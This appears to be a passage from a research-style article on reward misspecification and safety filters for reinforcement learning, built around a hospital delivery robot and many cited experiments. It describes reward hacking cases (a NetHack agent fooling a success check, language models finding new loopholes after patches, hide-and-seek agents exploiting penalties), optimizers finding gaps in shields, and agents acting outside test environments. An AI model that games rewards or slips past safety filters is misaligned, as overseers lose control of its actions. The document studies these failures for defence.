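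Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

The harm from maximizing only one attribute can depend on how far the others can fall. Suppose the attributes are speed and care, and their sum can be at most 10. Each positive unit adds 1 to utility, and each negative unit subtracts 3. With 5 units of each, utility is 10. A robot that maximizes only speed pushes care down to its floor. If the floor is 0, speed reaches 10 and utility is still 10. If the floor is −20, speed reaches 30 and utility drops to 30 − 60 = −30.

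The second theorem says when a large loss is certain. It assumes that for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then for any $u$, however low, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a level $B$ such that if $b_k < B$, full optimization of the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or lower. (If the proxy keeps fluctuating instead of settling at its highest value, utility may recover at times but keeps falling back.) In the example, a utility of −100 requires a floor of −55 or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness.

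The model has no shield, but one could be added by raising the minimum value of an attribute such as the safety of people in the corridor. The theorem allows any fixed minimums for the other attributes, so raising one doesn't prevent the loss if another omitted attribute can still fall far enough. The higher minimum may change how far that attribute must fall.

The theorem also assumes that utility, the resource constraint and the proxy are continuous. Utility and the constraint must strictly increase in every attribute, and the proxy must do so in every attribute it includes. The theorem further assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot eventually raises it as high as possible, but it doesn't establish how much training this takes.

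Real tasks often break these assumptions. In the model, all attributes compete with one another once the resource limit binds, but a delivery robot gains no speed by making the canteen food worse. A robot that has delivered all of the day's parcels may have no more reward to gain. The harm can also be limited, since a parcel that is already broken can't get much worse. The theorem is therefore a good reason to ask which omitted attributes the robot could trade for reward, and how far each could fall.

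### What stronger search finds

A stronger optimizer is more likely to find B, but it may also find a better version of the intended behaviour. If the robot learned a quiet route worth 9.5 points, it would ignore the fire door. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, includes cases of both.

One example comes from NetHack, a dungeon computer game. Researchers trained a reward model, a network that outputs rewards, on a language model's judgements about progress, and then used it to train an agent. The task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent recorded a 40 per cent success rate without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters keep changing appearance. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's success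 check counted the task as complete.

Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers speculated that the reward model had made the agent explore more deeply. This supports the claim that better search finds more exploits. The language model helped produce the reward but didn't write it as a program, and the flaw the agent exploited was in the success check.

The opposite happened in Minecraft, where agents could use a glitch to make an item appear in their inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. Agents that started from a model trained on a broad collection of human gameplay videos learned to exploit the glitch. Agents that started from a model specialized in the first few minutes of play did not, probably because they already knew how to make basic tools. Real tools led to larger rewards later, so the glitch was a poor choice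 for a competent agent.

### After researchers block an exploit

The most direct test of the argument would be to block a harmful behaviour, continue training and check whether a new harm appears. The closest real cases have mixed results.

In one case from Dharna and colleagues' collection, researchers trained a controller to keep plasma stable in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. It succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared the machine would eventually break and asked the researchers not to use the controller again. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it kept the plasma stable without the strain. The account doesn't mention the retrained controller finding another harmful method.

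A Pokémon agent with a reward for seeing new screens stayed in its starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing them. Raising the threshold for what counted as new made it explore the rest of the map.

Penalties have also reduced cheating by language models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points each time they caught a model using a known loophole during training. The true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced one model's total rate of reward hacking on programming problems outside the training task, from 38 to 15 per cent on one set and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. These rates cover all the tricks the researchers could recognize, so the model probably didn't just replace one of those tricks with another.

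A simulated game of hide-and-seek gives some support to the other side. Two teams trained against each other in a playground without boundaries, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and penalized agents for leaving the play area. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps out through the boundary so that the seekers couldn't use them. Because the penalty covered agents but not ramps, this looks like a nearest unblocked strategy. But both teams were constantly adapting to each other, so it's unclear whether the fix caused the new exploit. The only harm was also to the intended rules of the game.

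A pair of exploits in the video game StarCraft II is weaker evidence than it first appears. In one, agents let their opponents' defences recharge so that they could earn points for damaging them again. In the other, agents left the area that the training software controlled, which handed their armies to the game's competent built-in AI. Dharna and colleagues describe the second exploit as appearing after a patch for the first, but the researcher they quote places it in the first experiments, which did not reward damage.

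*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) matches the argument most closely. Researchers trained language models in simulated settings, such as drug patents and credit cards, and added patches as the models exploited loopholes. They extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five settings, and the models kept finding loopholes to the end. Some later exploits used the old mechanism but adapted to the wording of the patches. The researchers explain that many patches restricted the visible terms of the reward without changing the mechanism.

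However, a cumulative count of loopholes cannot fall, and most settings reached their highest scores early, so later exploits were not necessarily more harmful. The constraints also kept changing, unlike those of a fixed shield.

None of these experiments combines a fixed shield with a reward program written by a language model. Blocking a behaviour sometimes worked and sometimes led to a variation on it, but the experiments don't show how often either would happen behind a shield.

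### Penalties for side effects

One response is to penalize changes to the world in general, without listing them. In the corridor, B scores only two points more than C, so any side-effect penalty that is over two points larger for B than for C would put C ahead. The penalty doesn't have to measure the true harm accurately, but like a penalty for overrides, it has to match the scale of the reward. Amodei and colleagues also mention a limited impact budget, but a policy could have a reason to use all of it, as with a cost limit.

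The hard part is defining what counts as a change. The simplest measure is the distance from the initial state, but a robot that minimizes it would resist changes made by anyone, such as a nurse moving a trolley. The designer can instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues object that suddenly doing nothing isn't always passive, as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The measure also depends on how the designer represents the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

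Another option is to penalize the robot's influence, meaning how much its actions could affect the world. A common measure, empowerment, reflects how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts power to a million homes therefore adds only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot penalized for influence might also break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

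In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that held every omitted attribute constant would solve the problem, provided the proxy valued the other attributes correctly. Any gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. In practice, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree.

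### Constraints from data

Engineers can also learn constraints from people's choices or behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses preferences to infer both the cost function and its limit. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier methods for learning constraints from demonstrations independently of the reward.

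Whether a learned constraint would block B depends on the data. People who compare videos of the robot can object to an open fire door only if a video shows one, and a weakly trained robot may never produce that video. If the data are demonstrations and every porter closes the fire door, the learner has no example of leaving it open and has to decide whether that is dangerous or merely unusual. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses this problem by assessing the safety of states that the experts never visited. Such states would matter under a strong optimizer because it searches for reward wherever the learned constraint permits, including where the constraint is wrong.

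### Constraints proposed by language models

A language model that can write a reward program can also suggest what the program leaves out. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask a model to act as a safety expert and list three to five constraints before it starts a task. A second stage generates several candidate answers, combines and alters them, and selects one that is safe and effective.

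They tested this on language models that revise their own work over several rounds. When GPT-4 rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, toxicity increased over the rounds in 76 per cent of runs without the method and 37 per cent with it. With only the list of constraints, toxicity increased in 42 per cent of runs, so most of the improvement came from naming the harms in advance. In a second set of tasks, with simulated tools, the share of unsafe runs fell from 22 to 7 per cent.

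These results are encouraging, but two of the paper's tables give different rates of unsafe runs for the same method on GPT-3.5, 7 per cent in one and 2 per cent in the other. The experiments also used no shield and no policy trained on a reward, so they can't show whether a list of three to five constraints would still keep a policy safe after thousands of training steps.

For the hospital, an engineer could ask for such a list before training and build the useful items into the shield. Someone would have to turn "do not leave fire doors open" into a formal rule, and the robot would need a sensor to detect whether a door is open. If the same model writes the reward program and the constraints, it may overlook the same harm in both. Asking a different model, or the hospital's fire officer, would reduce that risk.

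### Less optimization or fewer options

Stopping training before the policy finds B would also work, if it has already found C. But waiting can be hard to learn because its reward comes late, and the policy may find the fire door first. More training then won't help, because B still earns more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that patches for individual behaviours are not enough, and its remedies include limits on how far a policy may drift.

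Marklund and colleagues make a stronger case for such limits. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount prevents this and still gives valuable results. Their argument is mathematical and concerns extremely capable systems in complex environments, under conditions in which simple or random behaviour is safe. The engineer of a delivery robot would still have to find the right amount for each new reward program.

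Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people update the objective as the robot works. In their model, this guarantees improvement up to a point if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often people update the objective. The hospital could similarly add a rule about fire doors after the first incident, but its safety layer would no longer be fixed, and the retrained robot might find another shortcut.

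Yudkowsky recommends approving a set of acceptable strategies instead of excluding bad ones. Taking the coils away from the fusion controller was a small step toward this, since it ruled out every strategy that used them. The hospital's shield could allow only approved routes, which would exclude the fire door even if nobody had thought about fires. But it would also block harmless shortcuts, and it would not stop the robot from throwing parcels while following an approved route.

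## When a stronger optimizer makes the safety layer more or less protective

Engineers can limit a policy's actions with approved routes and its skill with shorter training, but they would need neither if the safety layer could contain any policy, however strongly optimized. An ideal layer can provably do this for harms that the specification names.

### A theorem about perfect filters

Oh and colleagues start with the set $\Omega^*$ of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the robot in the corridor, speed 3 with one free cell lies outside this set, although the robot has not hit anything yet. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

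$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter never lets an unsafe action through and never changes a safe one, so it is as permissive as a filter can be without allowing failures.

Suppose that training with this filter produces a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment. The theorem guarantees that if the policy keeps running through the same filter, the robot never fails, and

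$$V_{\text{executed}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

where $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return of any policy that never fails. Stronger optimization reduces $\varepsilon$ and so brings the return closer to that best value. The probability of failure is zero for every policy, including a bad one.

The proof compares two maximizations. In the filtered environment, the policy can bring about the actions in the set $A_\phi(s)$, introduced above in connection with fallback actions. The first condition means that this set contains only safe actions, and the second means that it contains all of them. Finding the best policy with the filter and finding the best safe policy without it therefore lead to the same equation:

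$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\}$$

With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. A policy that runs through the filter after training also takes the same actions it took during training, so it loses no return when it moves to the real task.

The theorem assumes that training starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that the rewards, dynamics and filter do not change over time. The filter must also choose its replacement from the actions available to the policy, which rules out the hospital robot's emergency brake, since only an override can trigger it. If every action carries some risk because a patient may always step out in front of the robot, $\Omega^*$ may be empty, in which case the theorem doesn't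 apply.

"Best" here means best according to the reward program. In the crowded corridor, a perfect collision filter blocks the robot from pushing through the crowd. The robot can then either leave the fire door open, which scores 9 points, or wait, which scores 7. A policy that always waits is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 2. If training brings $\varepsilon$ down to 0.5, the robot must leave the fire door open at least three times in four. When the reward is misspecified, the theorem guarantees that a strongly optimized policy will do the harm that the filter doesn't name.

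*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games between two robots. If both have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies, so neither robot could do better by switching to another safe strategy. The paper leaves guarantees for imperfect filters open.

### Tests of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle, again inside a wall. They trained each policy with five random seeds.

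The experiments used two filters built from the same learned fallback policy. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops safely. A car that has stopped stays safe in these tasks, so the filter is valid if its simulation is accurate. The value-based filter uses a neural network to predict whether the car is still safe, which is faster but can be wrong.

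The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and on Circle the rollout-based filter led to clearly more. The researchers suggest that this filter kept the car from wasting time on crashes while it learned to drive fast.

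The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy and its neural network first needed 2 million training steps in the simulator, twenty times as many as the Goal policy. The tests support the theorem, but people wrote the rewards, and all methods had the same training budget, so the tests don't compare weak with strong optimization behind a filter.

### When training teaches caution

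More optimization improved safety for one of the unfiltered methods. This method used SAC, a standard algorithm, and ended each episode at the first violation, with no other penalty. The car crashed often at first, but its total number of violations levelled off as training continued.

Ending the episode works as a penalty because it takes away all later reward. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point per step for 500 steps by driving carefully, or 2 points per step with a 1 per cent chance at each step of a crash that ends the episode. The reckless robot lasts about 100 steps on average and earns about 200 points, compared with 500 for the careful one. A lightly trained policy may not have learned yet that careful driving earns more. Ending the episode after a crash doesn't work as a penalty if the reward program mostly subtracts points for time, and the same is true of overrides that end the episode.

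Other unfiltered agents, such as the one that Pranger and Könighofer trained near lava, didn't become safe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) penalized violations heavily and still got very unsafe policies in two of five tasks. In one of the two, called gravity, an agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well that could drag it in. The final policy without a shield broke the safety rule in 99.2 per cent of episodes.

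They explain that the more frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalties. Discounting may also have contributed, because with their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps ahead counts for about half a per cent of its size. More training therefore teaches caution only if unsafe behaviour lowers the learner's total discounted reward, and a reward program without a collision term may not ensure that.

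Some danger usually remains even when training goes well. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies to steer a simulated agent around obstacles and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials. But formal verification, which checks every possible input instead of a sample, showed that each of the five would act unsafely in some situations.

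That isn't surprising, because a policy that crashes in one trial in 200 has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a crash. In another test, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent without a shield and no collisions with a provably correct one. Training lasted only 500 episodes, so the study can't show whether longer training would have removed the remaining errors.

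### Errors in the filter

The theorem assumes that no unsafe action gets through. Suppose instead that there are $n$ unsafe behaviours within the policy's reach that would earn more than any safe one, and that the filter fails to block each with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.001$, weak training that tries 100 such behaviours has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that the filter misses. Strong training that tries 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance. To bring that back to 9.5 per cent, the engineer would need a filter that misses about one behaviour in 50,000.

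The reward program also affects $n$, because only profitable behaviours count. If every unsafe behaviour loses reward, $n$ is zero and a few gaps in the filter may do little harm. Searching over many reward programs raises $n$, because each program can make different unsafe behaviours profitable, and the same filter then has to block more of them.

The independence assumption is doubtful, and dropping it can move the result in either direction. Errors often cluster. In the obstacle task, Corsi and colleagues found about 60,000 small regions of unsafe inputs per policy, and could merge many of them into larger ones. Those errors were in policies, but a learned filter is also a neural network, so its errors may cluster too. If the 5,000 behaviours fall into 50 groups, and the filter blocks or misses each group as a whole, the chance of a gap is only 4.9 per cent.

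On the other hand, training doesn't try behaviours at random. If the reward rises steadily as the robot gets closer to a gap, training will move the policy towards it without trying thousands of alternatives.

The errors can also be more common where the reward is high. Brorholt and colleagues studied shields that estimate probabilities from the agent's experience and update the estimates during training. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the learned shield produced a slightly riskier and more rewarding policy than a shield with the true probabilities. The agent had visited profitable states more often, so the shield had less uncertain estimates for them and rated them as safer than states with little data. A shield that engineers fit once to data from an earlier policy could have the same bias.

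### Training against a learned filter

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct experiment on filter errors. A simulated cart with position $p$ and an acceleration between −1 and 1 moves along a track. The cart is safe while $p$ is between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at $p = -2$ and $p = 2$. The policy therefore has a constant incentive to leave the safe zone, which makes this a harder test than Goal or Circle.

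The researchers first trained a filter and a policy together. They then froze the filter and trained a new policy from scratch against it. They also trained policies behind an exact filter and behind filters based on a simplified model. The last column counts only episodes that could have stayed safe:

| Filter during training | Task return | Safe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.40 | 100 |
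| Learned, then frozen | −221.09 | 99.98 |
| Simplified model, strict setting | −241.39 | 99.95 |
| Simplified model, loose setting | −187.46 | 0.00 |

The best possible safe controller scored −219.37. The policy behind the frozen filter scored close to that and failed in about one episode in 5,000, although the reward favoured leaving the safe zone. This is good evidence that a policy doesn't automatically learn to get past a fixed, imperfect filter.

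The frozen filter had an advantage, however, because it had learned alongside a policy with the same reward and training algorithm. Its training had probably already covered most of what the new policy would try. A rewritten reward program could lead a policy into states that were rare in the filter's training. Zhang and colleagues also tested only the safest of three late versions of each policy, and didn't vary the amount of training. They note that the theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't guarantee the safety of their learned filter.

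While the filter learns, a setting determines how much predicted danger counts relative to the size of the filter's corrections. When this setting was lowered from half its usual value to a quarter, the share of the cart's episodes that were safe fell from 99.99 to 0.01 per cent. On the Circle task with a simulated car, the same reduction lowered the share only from 99.5 to 95.3 per cent. An engineer who tests a filter on one task may therefore learn little about how much error is tolerable on another.

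### A wrong model of the environment

The filters behind the last two rows of the table wrongly assume that the cart can change its speed instantly. Under the rule from *CBF-RL*, such a filter limits the cart's speed towards the edge to $\alpha$ times the remaining distance, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the strict setting and 3 in the loose one.

Suppose the cart starts at rest in the middle and accelerates as hard as it can. The loose filter doesn't intervene until the cart is 0.37 from the edge and moving at 1.12. Stopping from that speed takes a distance of 0.63, so the cart can't stop before it leaves the safe zone. The strict filter intervenes 0.90 from the edge, when the cart is moving at 0.45 and needs a distance of 0.10 to stop.

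A lightly trained policy that drove slowly might never have revealed the mistake. The trained policy left the safe zone in every episode behind the loose filter and earned a return of −187, higher than any safe policy could achieve. As with a cost limit, a reward above the safe optimum is a sign that the safety layer has failed.

The strict filter stayed almost perfectly safe despite its wrong model, but it scored 22 points lower than the exact one. This qualifies Oh and colleagues' advice to train with the most permissive filter available. Blocking additional actions provides a safety margin when the filter's model is wrong, though it has no benefit when the filter is perfect.

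A shield can also go wrong by looking too few steps ahead. In the crossroads task of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows one for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. The shield allows an action if it estimates that the agent can stay safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent over a set number of steps. The averages over 100 runs were:

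| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe (%) | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1 | 30.35 | 99.2 |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1 | 24.61 | 47.1 |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1 | 13.55 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0 | 8.27 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead made no difference, presumably because most of the danger came later. An agent that didn't know about the better reward on the risky road might have taken the safe one anyway. Once the agent had found that reward during training, only a longer lookahead kept it off the risky road. In the gravity task, even a short lookahead halved the rate of unsafe episodes, and each extension reduced both the risk and the reward. These shields updated their estimates during training, so only the lookahead was fixed.

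An earlier drone experiment also suggests that a filter's success can depend on what the policy proposes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies with the filter on and penalized them for needing correction. Among the policies they later flew on a real drone, violations occurred in 11.9, 6.3 and 2.7 per cent of training steps as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 1 to 10. A perfect filter would have prevented all of these violations, but the rates varied so much between trials that their order could be chance.

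In 2026, AI laboratories reported agents that acted outside their test environments. The barriers in these incidents mostly limited access to networks and files instead of checking each action against a formal model. The incidents were also not controlled comparisons of weaker and stronger training, so they don't serve as tests of shields.

### Why the benefit can shrink

The number of collisions behind a filter depends on how often the policy proposes something unsafe and how often the filter misses it. Stronger training can change both. Suppose every unsafe proposal would cause a collision if it got through:

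| Hospital robot | Unsafe proposals per week | Share missed | Collisions | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| Training taught it caution | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Training made it reckless | 500 | 1% | 5 | 495 |
| Training found the filter's gaps | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The filter prevents fewer collisions with the cautious robot than with the lightly trained one, but only because there are fewer to prevent. It also prevents fewer with the robot that found gaps in the filter, and the hospital is much worse off. With the reckless robot, the filter prevents five times as many collisions as with the lightly trained one, but the number of collisions also rises fivefold. An engineer therefore can't tell from the number of prevented collisions alone whether stronger training has made the hospital safer.

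*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports a robot-arm experiment that resembles the cautious case. The same learned filter was placed over a weak policy and a strong one. With the strong policy, each of the two methods compared had one violation, a single spilled sweet, and the filter made no unnecessary overrides. Both policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, so the strong one was more competent but had not been trained to maximize a reward.

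Wu and colleagues provide a larger comparison. Two four-legged robots played a game in which each tried to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. The researchers trained policies without a filter in four ways and then tested them with and without the same learned filter. The figures are the percentages of episodes without a violation, first for the symmetric game and then for a version with one attacker and one defender:

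| Training without a filter | Symmetric: off | Symmetric: on | Attack and defence: off | Attack and defence: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends on a violation | 84.2 | 87.6 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Penalty for violations | 75.9 | 89.2 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 | 84.3 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| Adjustable penalty (Lagrangian) | 69.1 | 91.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |

In both games, the filter helped least with the policy that was safest on its own. The benefit of one fixed filter can range from nothing to almost 25 percentage points, depending on the policy. The four policies differ in training method, not in how strongly they were optimized, so these results can't show what more training would do.

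### A filter added late or removed

The theorem applies to a policy together with the filter it trained with. If an engineer removes the filter, the guarantee no longer holds, however strongly the policy was optimized, and safety then depends on how much the policy relied on the filter. More optimization reduces that reliance only if unsafe proposals lower the policy's reward during training.

Adding a filter only after training can lower a policy's win rate without making it safer. In the symmetric game, the late filter made the robots safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. But in the attack-and-defence game, the win rate of the policy whose training episodes ended on a violation fell from 68 to 46 per cent, with no gain in safety. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them often.

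Policies that trained with the filter on won 76.5 per cent of the symmetric games and 77.5 per cent of the others, more than any other method, but they still broke a safety rule in 10 and 12 per cent of episodes, respectively. The researchers do not report how many of these violations came from errors in the filter. The game was also unusually demanding because an opponent could win by driving the robot into a violation. The opponent, a second optimizer, therefore had a reason to look for weaknesses, whereas people in a hospital corridor mostly have no such reason.

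### Checking a filter against every proposal

If the worry is that a strong optimizer will find an action the filter misses, testing the filter with one policy after another isn't enough. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give a check that doesn't depend on the policy. They train a filter by reinforcement learning but give it the form of a small optimization problem with known structure. For a system whose next state is $Ax + Bu$, the filter is safe for a set $X$ of states if

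$$Ax + B\,\phi(x,\hat u) \in X \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every proposal } \hat u$$

A solver searches for the starting state and proposal that would take the system furthest out of $X$. If the worst combination keeps the system inside $X$, no amount of training can produce a policy that takes it out. In the search example, $q$ is then zero, so $n$ no longer matters.

The check requires a worst-case search, which is a nonconvex problem and can be hard to solve for large systems. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its small optimization problem exactly. The researchers found that about ten approximate steps usually gave satisfactory performance, but a robot that uses this faster version doesn't have the guarantee. The matrices $A$ and $B$ also have to be right. If they describe a dry corridor, and a cleaner has just mopped it so that the robot takes twice as long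 to stop, the certificate doesn't apply.
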